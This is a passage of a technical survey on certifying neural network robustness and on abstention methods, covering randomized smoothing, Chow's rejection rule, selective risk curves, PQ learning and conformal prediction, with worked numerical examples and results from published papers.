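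None of the networks is a large language model, though the sentence filter is the closest to one. Its makers took sentences in which people ask whether they are talking to a robot, or ask for medical advice, and rephrased each in several ways. A language model turned every version into a list of 30 numbers, and the makers drew the smallest box that contained all versions of a sentence. The property to be proved is that a small classifier gives the same, correct answer throughout the box. This property failed for 61% of the boxes. However, a counterexample is a point in the box and may not correspond to any actual sentence.

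The sizes of the regions matter as much as the number of proofs. The winner proved 93 of 100 cases in one of the competition's image tasks, which involves a camera moving indoors, but the permitted movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or backwards. At that scale, covering the distance range of the runway detector's landing cone would take about 270 million intervals, before considering the other five parameters.

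The taxiing task shows a way to certify larger and more meaningful regions. Its designers put an image generator in front of the controller, so that the inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading and two numbers that vary the surroundings. A single box of input values then covers a range of positions. However, the proof applies only to images the generator can produce, and it does not show whether a real camera would produce the same images.

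### Certified accuracy and its limits

For image classifiers, researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no permitted change alters the answer. Ladner and colleagues give figures for six networks trained to be easy to certify. The winning verifier had up to 1,000 seconds per image.

| Images | Permitted change per value | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
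|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Training networks to be certifiable makes them much less accurate. Ordinary classifiers correctly label more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images, while the networks trained for a change of 8/255 correctly label fewer than 60% and have a certificate for only about 35%.

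The figures also depend on the verifier's time limit. At 2/255 the wide network has lower certified accuracy than the standard one, but the verifier also timed out on twice as many of its images. If all of those images were robust, the wide network's certified accuracy would be 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for the standard network.

Each row averages over all classes, so a class with hardly any certificates could go unnoticed. The row also gives no direct information about images outside the test set. A box around a test photograph contains only versions of that photograph with slightly changed pixels, so a new photograph of the same runway, taken a second later, would almost certainly fall outside it. The developer can run the verifier on the new image, but that may take minutes, and even if it proves the answer stable, nobody will have checked during a landing whether the answer is correct.

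### Certifying by adding noise

Randomized smoothing gives each new input its own certificate and works with networks of any size, because it only needs to run the model. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter worked out its exact guarantee in 2019. The method replaces the original classifier with a smoothed one, whose answer is the class that the original gives most often when someone adds random noise to the input. To certify an input, the system does the following:

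1. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input and runs the classifier on each.
2. It takes the most frequent class, using a separate small sample so that the choice does not bias the count.
3. From the count, it calculates a lower bound p on the probability of that class, with a confidence such as 99.9%.
4. If p is above 0.5, it returns the class with a certified radius of σ·Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise it abstains.

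Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations under the normal curve. The formula comes from the worst case, in which a flat boundary separates the top class from everything else. If the boundary is at a distance d from the input, a noisy copy stays on the same side as the input with probability Φ(d/σ). So if the measured probability is p, the boundary is at distance d = σ·Φ⁻¹(p). Cohen and his co-authors proved that no other boundary with the same p allows a smaller change to overturn the answer.

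With σ = 0.5, the radius is 1.16 when p is 0.99, 0.64 when p is 0.9 and 0.13 when p is 0.6. The same model's guaranteed radius can therefore be nine times as large on one image as on another. The radius measures the total change across the image, so a radius of 0.64 allows a change of about 3/255 in every value of a 32-by-32 colour image, or a much larger change in a few pixels.

Computing the certificate takes a lot of computation. If all of 1,000 noisy copies agree, the 99.9% lower bound on p is 0.993 and the radius is 1.23. A radius of 1.91 requires 100,000 copies that all agree. On ImageNet, a large set of everyday photographs, the 2019 paper reported a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5, and later methods have raised that figure.

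Smoothing can affect some classes much more than others. Suppose the inputs of one class lie in a narrow band with another class on both sides, as a rare type of road sign might lie among variants of a common one. If an input is at the centre of a band of width w, a noisy copy of it stays in the band with probability 2Φ(w/2σ) − 1, which exceeds 0.5 only if w is greater than 1.35σ. With σ = 0.5, a class in a band narrower than 0.67 loses all its certificates, even if the original classifier was right on every input in the band.

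Worse, the smoothed classifier can assign an input from a narrow class to the neighbouring class and certify that wrong answer. In a band 0.5 wide, 62% of the noisy copies of the central point land outside the band, so the classifier gives that point the wrong class with a certified radius of about 0.15. The certificate is still valid, because changes smaller than this radius leave the answer unchanged. Adding more noise gives wide classes larger radii, but it also stops the classifier from predicting more of the narrow ones.

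### Mapping the inputs that lead to an answer

A standard verifier returns one verdict for a whole region, and that verdict is negative if the property fails at a single point, even if it holds almost everywhere else. Preimage approximation instead estimates which inputs lead to a given output. In the small network, if A's fixed bonus falls from 0.7 to 0.4, B wins in a strip around the diagonal, where x₁ + x₂ is between 0.9 and 1.1. A verifier would report a counterexample, such as both pixels at 0.5. It is more useful to know that A still wins on 81% of the square, in the two corners on either side of the strip.

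PREMAP2, the method of Björklund and colleagues, finds such areas with the same linear bounds. Wherever the linear lower bound on the margin is positive, the network is certain to produce the required output. On the altered network, splitting where the first unit switches on certifies the inputs with x₁ + x₂ up to 0.8 or above 1.1, which make up 72.5% of the square. Splitting again where the second unit switches on recovers the full 81%.

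On larger networks, PREMAP2 uses random samples to estimate which piece has the largest gap between the certified area and the true one, then splits that piece next. Users can stop it at any time and keep a valid map. It can also compute a region that encloses the true area, and any input outside that region is certain not to produce the output.

PREMAP2 was at least ten times faster than its predecessor on control tasks and completed three times as many of the harder cases in which a patch, such as a sticker or a sunbeam, covers part of an image. For a patch, the certified region is the set of patterns that the patch can contain without changing the model's answer.

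This kind of result suits uneven assurance because it shows where in a domain the property holds. However, the 81% is a share of the area, and most of the inputs users send may fall in the remaining strip. PREMAP2 lets developers weight inputs by how often they expect them, which makes the percentage more relevant but also makes it depend on that forecast. The weights don't affect the guarantee for each certified input.

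### A check on every input

A globally robust network comes with a bound on how fast its scores can change anywhere, so the system can check each input as it arrives with very little extra computation. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, build on a design by Leino and colleagues. For each pair of classes i and j, the developers calculate a number L_ij such that moving the input by a distance ε changes the difference between the two scores by at most ε·L_ij. When the network picks class j, the system certifies the answer if

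f_j(x) − f_i(x) > ε·L_ij for every other class i

and can reject the input otherwise. Suppose that the top class leads one rival by 3, with L = 2, and another by 2.4, with L = 4. The answer is then safe against the first rival up to a distance of 1.5, but against the second only up to 0.6. If the required ε is 1, the system should reject the input. Since L depends on the pair of classes, some classes need a much larger lead than others to earn the same certificate.

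L is usually an overestimate, because developers calculate it by multiplying together the most that each layer can stretch a change. For the original small network this gives 4.47, although the margin never changes faster than 1.41. When both pixels are black, the margin is 0.7, so the check certifies a radius of only 0.16, even though A wins on the entire square. Unless training limits how much the layers stretch changes, the system will reject most of its inputs.

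The check needs no list of test images, so it applies equally to new and old scenes. But a network that mistakes a taxiway for a runway will still pass if it scores "runway" far enough above the other labels.

### Errors in the certifier

A certificate can be wrong if the program that issued it has flaws. Tobler and colleagues found three in Leino and colleagues' published code. To exploit one of them, they trained a digit classifier with no special robustness, then repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last. The changes cancel out, so the network behaves as before, but the very small weights made the code calculate far too low a value for L. The code reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were correctly classified and robust to changes of up to 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found changes within that limit that altered the answer for 8,682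 of the certified images.

The certifier also accepted any output in which all scores were equal, at any radius. An attacker who knew the weights could search for an input that produced such a tie. Rounding caused the remaining flaw by turning L into zero for networks with extremely small weights.

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a language in which a computer checks a proof that the code meets its specification. The replacement calculates L with exact fractions, using a method that cannot underestimate it. The proof covers the certifier, but the network still runs with rounded arithmetic, so some risk remains.

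At the 2026 competition, the organisers penalised eight of the 13 tools for wrong answers or missing counterexamples. Agate, an early version of a new tool, received 955 of these penalties, many because of a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, received 94, and the winner received one. The organisers can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, but a false proof may go unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample. In the long term, the organisers want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

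A correct proof may not apply to the deployed network. Developers usually convert a model to another file format before verifying it, and *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes how the conversion can change details such as the padding around an image. The proof then holds for the converted network, while the deployed one computes something slightly different. The paper's system defines, runs and analyses a network from a single description in Lean, a proof-checking language, and accepts results from outside verifiers only after checking them against that description.

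Rounding creates a similar gap, because most proofs assume exact arithmetic. Developers can close it by proving properties with a margin larger than the rounding error. Uddin and colleagues estimated that rounding could shift the outputs of their small networks by about 10⁻¹³, and proved key properties of their simplest model with a margin of 10⁻⁹.

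## Deciding when to abstain

Certificates cover only some of the inputs a system receives. When an input has no certificate, or the model's confidence is low, the system can abstain, which means withholding its normal output. But a doctor then has to read the scan, or a pilot has to find the runway, without the system's help. Developers therefore need a rule for when the benefit of an answer outweighs the risk that it is wrong.

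### Chow's rule

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the rule that most later methods build on. Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and abstaining costs c. If the most probable class has probability p, answering costs 1 − p on average. The system should answer only when that is no more than c, which means when

p ≥ 1 − c

With c = 0.2, one error is as bad as five abstentions, and the threshold is 0.8. For an input with a top probability of 0.75, the expected loss is 0.25 for answering and 0.2 for abstaining, so the system should abstain. At 0.85, the expected loss for answering is 0.15, so it should answer. No other rule has a lower average loss, because this one chooses the option with the lower expected loss on every input.

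Some errors are worse than others. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* gives the general form of the rule, which is to abstain when the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from abstaining. Suppose the loss is 10 for missing a hazard, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for abstaining. The system should output "clear" only if the probability of a hazard is at most 5%, and "hazard" only if it is at least 50%. It should therefore abstain when the probability that the way is clear is 94%, but report a hazard when the probability of one is only 50%.

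Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the abstention rate at each threshold. If lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.79 makes the system answer another 3% of its inputs, about a fifth of those answers will be wrong, which adds 0.6 percentage points to the error rate. Adding up these steps gives the total error rate without any labelled examples.

All of this assumes that the model's probabilities are right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that when these probabilities contain errors, Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and abstentions, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of 0.2, so Chow's rule answers when the highest probability is above 0.8. If the model assigns 0.85 to one class on inputs where it is right only 70% of the time, the rule answers at an average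 loss of 0.3. Raising the threshold for that class above 0.85 would make the model abstain on these inputs without causing more abstentions on the other classes.

### The risk curve

Developers often cannot put an exact price on an error, so they look at what happens across all thresholds. The *answer rate* is the share of inputs that the system answers, and the *selective risk* is the share of those answers that are wrong. Here are ten predictions, sorted by the model's score:

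| Score | Correct? | Answer rate | Errors so far | Selective risk | Risk with ideal order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Yes | 10% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.97 | Yes | 20% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.95 | Yes | 30% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.91 | No | 40% | 1 | 25% | 0% |
| 0.88 | Yes | 50% | 1 | 20% | 0% |
| 0.84 | Yes | 60% | 1 | 16.7% | 0% |
| 0.77 | Yes | 70% | 1 | 14.3% | 0% |
| 0.70 | No | 80% | 2 | 25% | 12.5% |
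| 0.62 | Yes | 90% | 2 | 22.2% | 22.2% |
| 0.55 | No | 100% | 3 | 30% | 30% |

The risk curve plots selective risk against answer rate. In the example of ten predictions, a system with a threshold of 0.8 answers six inputs and gets one wrong, a risk of 16.7%. Raising the threshold to 0.9 increases the risk to 25%, because the system drops two correct answers and keeps the confident mistake. With so few predictions, this increase could easily be chance. A developer who picks a threshold from data needs a finite-sample certificate to know what risk to expect later.

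The last column shows what would happen if the model scored every correct prediction above every wrong one. The risk would stay at zero until the system had given all seven correct answers. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) calls the distance between the real curve and this ideal one the selective classification gap. If the model's accuracy on all inputs is a, the best possible accuracy at answer rate r is 1 when r ≤ a and a/r when r > a. In the table, the gap is 25 percentage points at an answer rate of 40% and averages about 9 points over the ten rows.

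The gap between a classifier that abstains on some inputs and an ideal one that would reject its mistakes first is provably at most the sum of several contributions. Some inputs are ambiguous even to a perfect classifier, and the model may be too simple for the task. Its scores may also rank inputs in the wrong order. A finite test set adds chance variation, and imperfect training or distribution shift can widen the gap.

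### Why order matters more than calibration

A model is calibrated if its scores match its success rate, so that it is right on 80% of the inputs to which it gives a score of 0.8. A calibrated model's scores can still be useless for deciding when to abstain. If a model is right 70% of the time and gives every input a score of 0.7, it is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

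Conversely, a developer can ruin the calibration without changing the risk curve. Squaring all ten scores in the table turns 0.91 into 0.83 and 0.55 into 0.30, but it keeps the scores in the same order, so every point on the curve stays the same. With a fixed threshold of 0.8, however, the system would now answer four inputs instead of six. Calibration therefore matters only for choosing the right point on the curve.

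The most common way to calibrate a classifier is temperature scaling. It divides the raw class scores by a number T before converting them into probabilities. With two classes this cannot change the order of the inputs. With three it can, as an example from Rabanser and Papernot shows. Input A has raw scores of −2, −3 and −3, and input B has 0, −0.1 and −3:

| | Top probability, T = 1 | Top probability, T = 3 |
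|---|---|---|
| Input A | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| Input B | 0.512 | 0.428 |

Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps are very rare because the two inputs' curves cross only at isolated temperatures. That argument is weaker than it sounds, because the order stays reversed beyond the crossing point, in this example at every temperature above about 1.7. Their measurements are better evidence. They tested three networks of different sizes on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs of 100 kinds of object. Temperature scaling improved the calibration of all three but left the gap largely unchanged.

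A deep ensemble, which averages the outputs of five separately trained networks, reduced the gap most. An ensemble can change how inputs rank by confidence because it adds new information. Suppose three networks are 90% sure an image shows a cat and the other two are 90% sure it shows a dog. The average for "cat" is only 58%, so this image now ranks below one on which all five networks are 85% sure. The ensemble takes five times the computation of a single network.

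They also describe a test for whether better ordering is possible. A developer trains a small network to predict the classifier's errors from its internal features. If this network predicts the errors better than the classifier's own confidence does, the confidence scores leave out usable information. On CIFAR-100 and a set of car photographs, the test showed much room for improvement in ordinary and temperature-scaled models, but little in the ensembles.

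An improvement in how a model ranks inputs on familiar data may not carry over to data from a new place. In a cancer-detection task, the accuracy gap between the model's ranking and a perfect one grew when the test images came from a different hospital system. It also grew when researchers added stronger blur, noise and weather effects to ordinary photographs. In both cases, abstention separated easy inputs from hard ones less well. Part of the increase is unavoidable, because a less accurate model has more errors to misplace. Even when inputs are ranked at random, the average gap rises from about 5 points at 95% accuracy to 18 points at 80%. Whatever the cause of the wider gap, a threshold that worked at the old hospital can let through far more errors at the new one.

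### Groups that abstention leaves behind

Abstention can also fail for one group of inputs while improving average accuracy. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested this on five datasets in which models tend to rely on a misleading clue. One contains chest X-rays of patients with and without fluid around the lungs. Doctors commonly treat the fluid with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then misses patients with fluid but no tube, who are the most likely to be undiagnosed.

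Average accuracy rose with more abstention on all five datasets, but the results for the worst group varied:

- In photographs labelled by hair colour, where gender was the misleading clue, the worst group's accuracy fell as the model abstained more.
- On the X-rays and two other datasets, it sometimes rose a little and sometimes fell.
- On pairs of sentences, where the model had to judge whether one follows from the other, it rose from 65% to 75% when the model answered only half of its inputs. The second-worst group went from 77% to 95%. The worst group's error rate had been one and a half times as high as that group's, and became five times as high.

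Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, which is the model's confidence, counted as positive when its prediction is right and negative when it is wrong. Abstaining removes the inputs with margins near zero. They prove that if the margins follow a symmetric distribution of a broad type that includes the normal curve, abstention raises accuracy when the model's accuracy without abstention is above 50% and lowers it when that accuracy is below 50%.

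Suppose a majority group makes up 90% of inputs and has an average margin of 1.5, while the minority group's average is −0.5. Margins in both groups follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1. The system abstains when its confidence is below 1, which corresponds to a probability of 88% on this scale.

| | Answering everything | Abstaining below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority's accuracy | 93% | 99% |
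| Minority's accuracy | 31% | 18% |
| Overall accuracy | 87% | 95% |
| Majority's answer rate | 100% | 70% |
| Minority's answer rate | 100% | 38% |

The minority gets fewer answers, and more than four in five of those answers are wrong. A developer who saw only the overall figures would still think the threshold worked well.

As a remedy, Jones and colleagues trained the model to minimise the loss of whichever group was doing worst, instead of the average loss, before letting it abstain. Accuracy became similar across groups, and abstention then improved it for all of them. This method needs group labels for the training data, so it cannot help a group that nobody has identified.

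Rabanser and Papernot accept the finding and recommend reporting the gap for each sensitive group. They also warn that an institution could use uncertainty as an excuse to turn away people it would rather not serve. Their theory could also help find neglected groups. Drawing on work by Gollakota and colleagues, they show that an extra network can beat the classifier's own confidence only if that confidence is miscalibrated on some subset of inputs. Calibration within groups therefore matters for abstention, even though overall calibration does not. If the confidence scores for the minority matched the classifier's accuracy on it, they would be low, and the system would abstain there first.

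### When new inputs need not resemble old ones

A risk curve describes inputs like those in the test set. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, asked what a system can guarantee when later inputs may come from anywhere, including from an opponent who has studied the model. Their approach is called PQ learning, after the training distribution P and the distribution Q of the inputs met in use. The learner receives labelled examples from P and unlabelled inputs from Q. It produces a classifier and a set S of inputs on which to answer, and it has to keep two quantities small:

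- the abstention rate on P, the probability that a new input from P falls outside S
- the error rate on Q, the probability that an input from Q is inside S and receives a wrong answer

No method can guarantee a low abstention rate for every Q, because if Q has nothing in common with P, the right response may be to abstain on every input. However, the abstention rate on Q is at most the rate on P plus the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of inputs.

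The error rate on Q measures wrong answers as a share of all inputs in Q, whereas selective risk measures them as a share of the inputs the system answers. If a system answers only 2% of Q and gets half of those wrong, its error rate on Q is 1%, but an answer that a user receives has a 50% chance of being wrong.

A example with intervals on a line shows where such a guarantee can come from. Suppose the correct label is positive inside some interval and negative outside it, and the training data has positives at 0.4 and 0.6 and negatives at 0.2 and 0.8. The interval must then start between 0.2 and 0.4 and end between 0.6 and 0.8. Every such interval contains 0.5 and excludes 5, so the system can safely label 0.5 positive and 5 negative. Some of these intervals contain 0.3 and others don't, so the system should abstain there. Distance from the training data is a poor guide to when to abstain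 here, because the system can safely label 5, which is much further from any example than 0.3 is.

Now suppose the positives could lie in two intervals. One could cover 0.4 to 0.6 and the other 5, so the label at 5 is uncertain. Even the label at 0.5 is uncertain, because the two intervals could be small and surround only 0.4 and 0.6. The same data now determines only the labels of the four examples. The guarantee therefore depends on the assumption about which rules are possible, and the developer has to justify that assumption separately.

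### How the PQ algorithm works

Abstaining wherever two rules disagree would be too cautious in most problems, because some rule that fits the data will usually disagree about almost any input. The algorithm of Goldwasser and colleagues, Rejectron, abstains only where the disagreement affects many of the new inputs:

1. It trains an ordinary classifier h on the labelled examples.
2. It searches for a rival rule that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees on more than a share ε of the new inputs it would still answer, measured against all the new inputs.
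3. It abstains wherever h and the rival disagree.
4. It repeats the search until no such rival exists, which takes at most 1/ε rounds.

In the one-interval example, let h be the interval from 0.4 to 0.6 and let ε be 10%. Of 100 new inputs, 30 are near 0.3, 5 are near 0.7 and the rest are at 0.5 or 5. The interval from 0.25 to 0.75 also fits the training data but disagrees with h on 35 inputs, so the algorithm abstains on those and answers the other 65. If only 9 inputs had been near 0.3 or 0.7, the disagreement would have been below ε, so the algorithm would have answered everything and could have made as many as 9 errors.

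The search in step 2 uses ordinary training on an artificial dataset. The dataset contains many copies of each training example with h's label, plus each new input with the opposite of h's label. A rule that fits this data well serves as the rival.

The proof relies on the true rule being a possible rival, since it belongs to the assumed class and agrees with h on the training data. The algorithm therefore could not have stopped if h were wrong on more than a share ε of the new inputs. The algorithm also never abstains on a training example, so it will rarely abstain on further inputs from P.

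With n labelled examples and n new inputs, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate on Q is at most 2ε and the abstention rate on P is at most ε, where

ε = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n

Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class of rules can label in every possible way. For intervals it is 2, since no interval can label three points positive, negative, positive. With 95% confidence and n = 10,000, the bound allows a 26% error rate on Q and 13% abstention on P. With a million examples, the figures are 3.1% and 1.5%. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no algorithm can make the sum of the two rates shrink faster than the square root of d/n for every class. Large neural networks have VC dimensions in the millions or more, so the bound is not useful for them at realistic amounts of data.

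Rejectron needs the new inputs before it decides when to abstain, because an opponent who finds one input that the classifier gets wrong can send it repeatedly, and a rule fixed in advance will answer it every time. With the new inputs in hand, Rejectron can take the repetition into account. To test this, the researchers trained a classifier on lower-case letters, then either repeated its errors many times or mixed in capitals. A variant of the algorithm that ignores labels kept its accuracy high and abstained mostly on the repeated errors or the capitals.

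The search for rivals can be computationally hard because the artificial dataset contains, by design, labels that conflict with h. Kalai and Kanade later found an algorithm that needs a less powerful training procedure, according to *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023). They also proved that PQ learning is computationally equivalent to an older problem, reliable learning.

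Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the correct label for a given input never changes. This assumption fails if, for example, a law redefines which images are illegal. They also advise against PQ learning when the classifier would abstain mainly on inputs from one group. For a face classifier trained mostly on light-skinned people, they recommend collecting better data or not using machine learning.

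### Refusing a whole deployment

Sometimes the choice is whether to use a model at a new site at all. *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes work on this question by Klivans and colleagues, called testable learning under distribution shift. The learner examines labelled training data and unlabelled data from the new site, then either produces a classifier with a low error rate there or refuses the entire site. The definition requires it to accept when the new data comes from the training distribution, so that it cannot always refuse.

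In the interval example with 35 doubtful inputs, such a learner could refuse all 100, while Rejectron would still answer 65. Klivans and colleagues hoped that the simpler yes-or-no decision would allow faster algorithms, and researchers have since found some for particular classes. But Patel and colleagues then proved that the two problems are equivalent without assumptions about the distributions.

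### Abstaining in a stream of inputs

Many systems must handle inputs one at a time, as they arrive, rather than in batches. Goel and co-authors introduced a model of this setting in 2023. Some inputs are clean, meaning they come from a fixed distribution, and an adversary chooses the others. The learner isn't told which are which. For each input, it either answers or abstains, and then receives the correct label. Every wrong answer counts against it, but abstentions count only on clean inputs.

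Blanchard and colleagues show that a learner that knows the clean distribution can make at most d ln(1 + β)/ln(4/3) mistakes over T inputs while abstaining on at most 2T/β clean inputs on average, where the developer chooses β. For a million inputs, with d = 2 and β equal to a million, it makes at most 96 mistakes and abstains on at most 2 clean inputs on average, however many inputs the adversary adds.

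The simplest case shows how this is possible. Suppose that numbers above an unknown cut-off are positive, that clean inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that the examples so far place the cut-off between 0.40 and 0.44. When 0.41 arrives, the learner answers "negative", because that label is consistent with three-quarters of the remaining range. If the answer is wrong, the range shrinks to a quarter of its width. Mistakes therefore narrow the range quickly, which limits how many the learner can make. The learner starts abstaining only when the range is narrower than about one-millionth, when clean inputs almost never fall inside it. An adversary can send as many inputs there as it likes, but abstaining on them carries no penalty.

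This is almost the opposite of Chow's rule. The learner guesses while its uncertainty is large, because a mistake then teaches it a lot, and abstains when little is left to learn. That suits Blanchard and colleagues' example of a processor that guesses which branch a program will take so that it can start work early, since a wrong guess only wastes some computation. It would be unsafe for landing an aircraft, where any one of the 96 mistakes could be fatal.

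Learning is harder when the clean distribution is unknown. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first method that works for every class with a finite VC dimension. Over T inputs, its mistakes and its abstentions on clean inputs both grow roughly as T^(3/4), or about 32,000 in a million inputs if we ignore constants and logarithms. Blanchard and colleagues later reduced both to roughly T^(1/2), or about 1,000, for the simplest classes. They also proved that reducing either further must increase the other.

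These results hold against an adversary that fixes its inputs in advance. If the adversary can react to the learner's decisions, the guarantees of both papers cover only classes with extra structure, such as linear classifiers. Both papers also give versions for the case where the learner does not see the correct label after abstaining, as would often happen in practice.

### An agent that stops acting

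Unlike a wrong answer about a photograph, a wrong turn of the steering wheel changes the situations the car faces afterwards. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends PQ learning to agents that copy an expert. The learner has recordings of the expert's situations and actions in a training environment, but only the situations from a new environment, such as dashcam footage without the steering commands. The agent should rarely stop in the training environment, and in the new one it should do nearly as well as the expert until it stops.

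The SeqRejectron algorithm picks one policy that fits the recordings, along with a small set of other policies, called validators, that fit them equally well. The agent follows the chosen policy until a validator disagrees with it, then stops. For example, policies that all brake the same way on dry roads might differ on ice, and the agent would then stop.

A small set of validators is enough, even though the recordings may fit a vast number of policies. To prove this, suppose we draw 19 validators and the expert's true policy at random from the same pool. By symmetry, the chance that the expert disagrees with the agent before any validator does is at most 1 in 20 on any given journey. A result from game theory turns this bound for a random expert into a guarantee for every possible expert. The algorithm draws a few such sets of validators to increase confidence.

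The amount of data needed does not grow with the length of the journey, provided that the total possible penalty and the number of candidate policies do not grow either. Applying Rejectron separately to each step would need up to 40,000 times as many recordings for a journey of 200 steps. Because the amount still depends on the number of candidate policies, a network with a million 32-bit parameters would need billions of recordings for a 10% tolerance, even ignoring constants. Experts who act partly at random are harder to copy. For them, halving the tolerance requires at least eight times as many labelled recordings, compared with four times for predictable experts.

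The method also needs footage of the expert in the new environment, so it offers no guarantee in conditions that nobody has recorded. The basic version doesn't score what happens after the agent stops, so a car that halted on a railway crossing could score well. To address this, Goel and colleagues analyse a second version in which the expert takes over and the rest of the journey counts towards the score. This version rules out stopping where the expert cannot recover, but it assumes that the expert takes control immediately.

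## Certifying error rates region by region

Abstaining on doubtful inputs lowers the error rate, but the developer still has to show how often the remaining answers are wrong. A random sample of labelled inputs can put an upper limit on that rate in each region if the developer fixes the model, the region and the answering rule before counting errors.

### Counting errors

Suppose the system answers n of the labelled inputs and gets E of them wrong. If its true error rate is p, the probability of E errors or fewer is

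F(E; n, p) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to E

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i inputs out of n. This probability falls as p rises. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the value of p at which it reaches δ, the chance of a wrong certificate that the developer is willing to accept. If the true error rate were above the bound, so few errors would occur with a probability below δ.

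With no errors, the formula simplifies to (1 − p)ⁿ. To show an error rate below 10% at 95% confidence, the developer needs 0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which takes 29 answers. With one wrong answer, the developer needs 46 answers in total, and with two, 61.

A developer who certifies fifty regions this way runs a 5% risk on each. If all fifty had error rates just over 10% and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one wrong certificate could reach 92%. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, splits the 5% equally, so each region gets 0.1%. The chance of any wrong certificate is then at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. Each region now needs 66 answers without an error, since 66 is the smallest n for which 0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.001.

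The error count also depends on the labels. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, flipped 10% of the labels at random before setting a threshold for a small language model. The model's answer rate fell from 85% to 8.5%, because most flips made a right answer look like an error. Random labelling mistakes therefore make the model answer less often rather than less safely. Annotators who make the same mistakes as the model are more dangerous, because they hide its errors.

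### Letting the data choose the threshold

Developers usually want the data to set the confidence threshold as well. If they try many thresholds and keep the one that looks best, the error count will be too low, because some threshold will look good by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, limit the number of attempts with a binary search:

1. Sort the m labelled examples by the model's confidence.
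2. Place the threshold in the middle of the list, count the errors above it and calculate the binomial bound, using a failure probability of δ divided by the number of steps.
3. If the bound is below the target error rate, try a lower threshold, so that the system answers more. Otherwise try a higher one.
4. Repeat, halving the remaining range each time. This takes log₂ m steps, rounded up.

With 5,000 examples there are 13 steps. Geifman and El-Yaniv set δ to 0.1% and tested the resulting thresholds on fresh images:

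| Images | Target error rate | Answer rate | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 1% | 78.6% | 0.9% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 2% | 21.3% | 1.9% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 10% | 59.5% | 9.4% |
| ImageNet, one guess | 2% | 25.9% | 1.6% |
| ImageNet, five guesses | 2% | 59.4% | 1.9% |

The proof they sketch has a gap because it treats the threshold at each step as fixed, although every threshold after the first depends on errors already counted. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by listing the thresholds in advance from strict to lenient, testing them in that order and stopping at the first failure. The final threshold can be bad only if the first bad threshold on the list passed its test, which has probability at most δ. Each test can therefore use the full δ.

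### Conformal prediction

Instead of choosing between one answer and none, a system can output a set of answers that is likely to contain the right one. Conformal prediction builds such sets from the errors on a separate calibration set. Suppose a model predicts how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure, and the developer knows the results of nine patients who were not in the training data. The common "split" version works as follows:

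1. Calculate the size of the model's error for each of the nine patients and sort them. Suppose they are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 11 and 15 mmHg.
2. For 80% coverage, multiply 0.8 by the number of patients plus one, and round up. This gives 8, so take the eighth smallest error, 11.
3. For a new patient, report the prediction plus or minus 11. If the model predicts a fall of 12, the range is 1 to 23.

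The guarantee assumes that all ten patients come from the same population, so the new patient's error is equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the eight smallest, in which case the range contains the true value. This holds for any model, though a bad model produces wide ranges. For 95% coverage, the developer would need the tenth smallest of nine errors, which does not exist, so the range would be infinite. The developer would need errors from at least 19 patients, not counting the new one.

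A classifier can use the same method with a different measure of error, such as one minus the probability the model assigns to the correct label. The set then contains every label whose probability is high enough.

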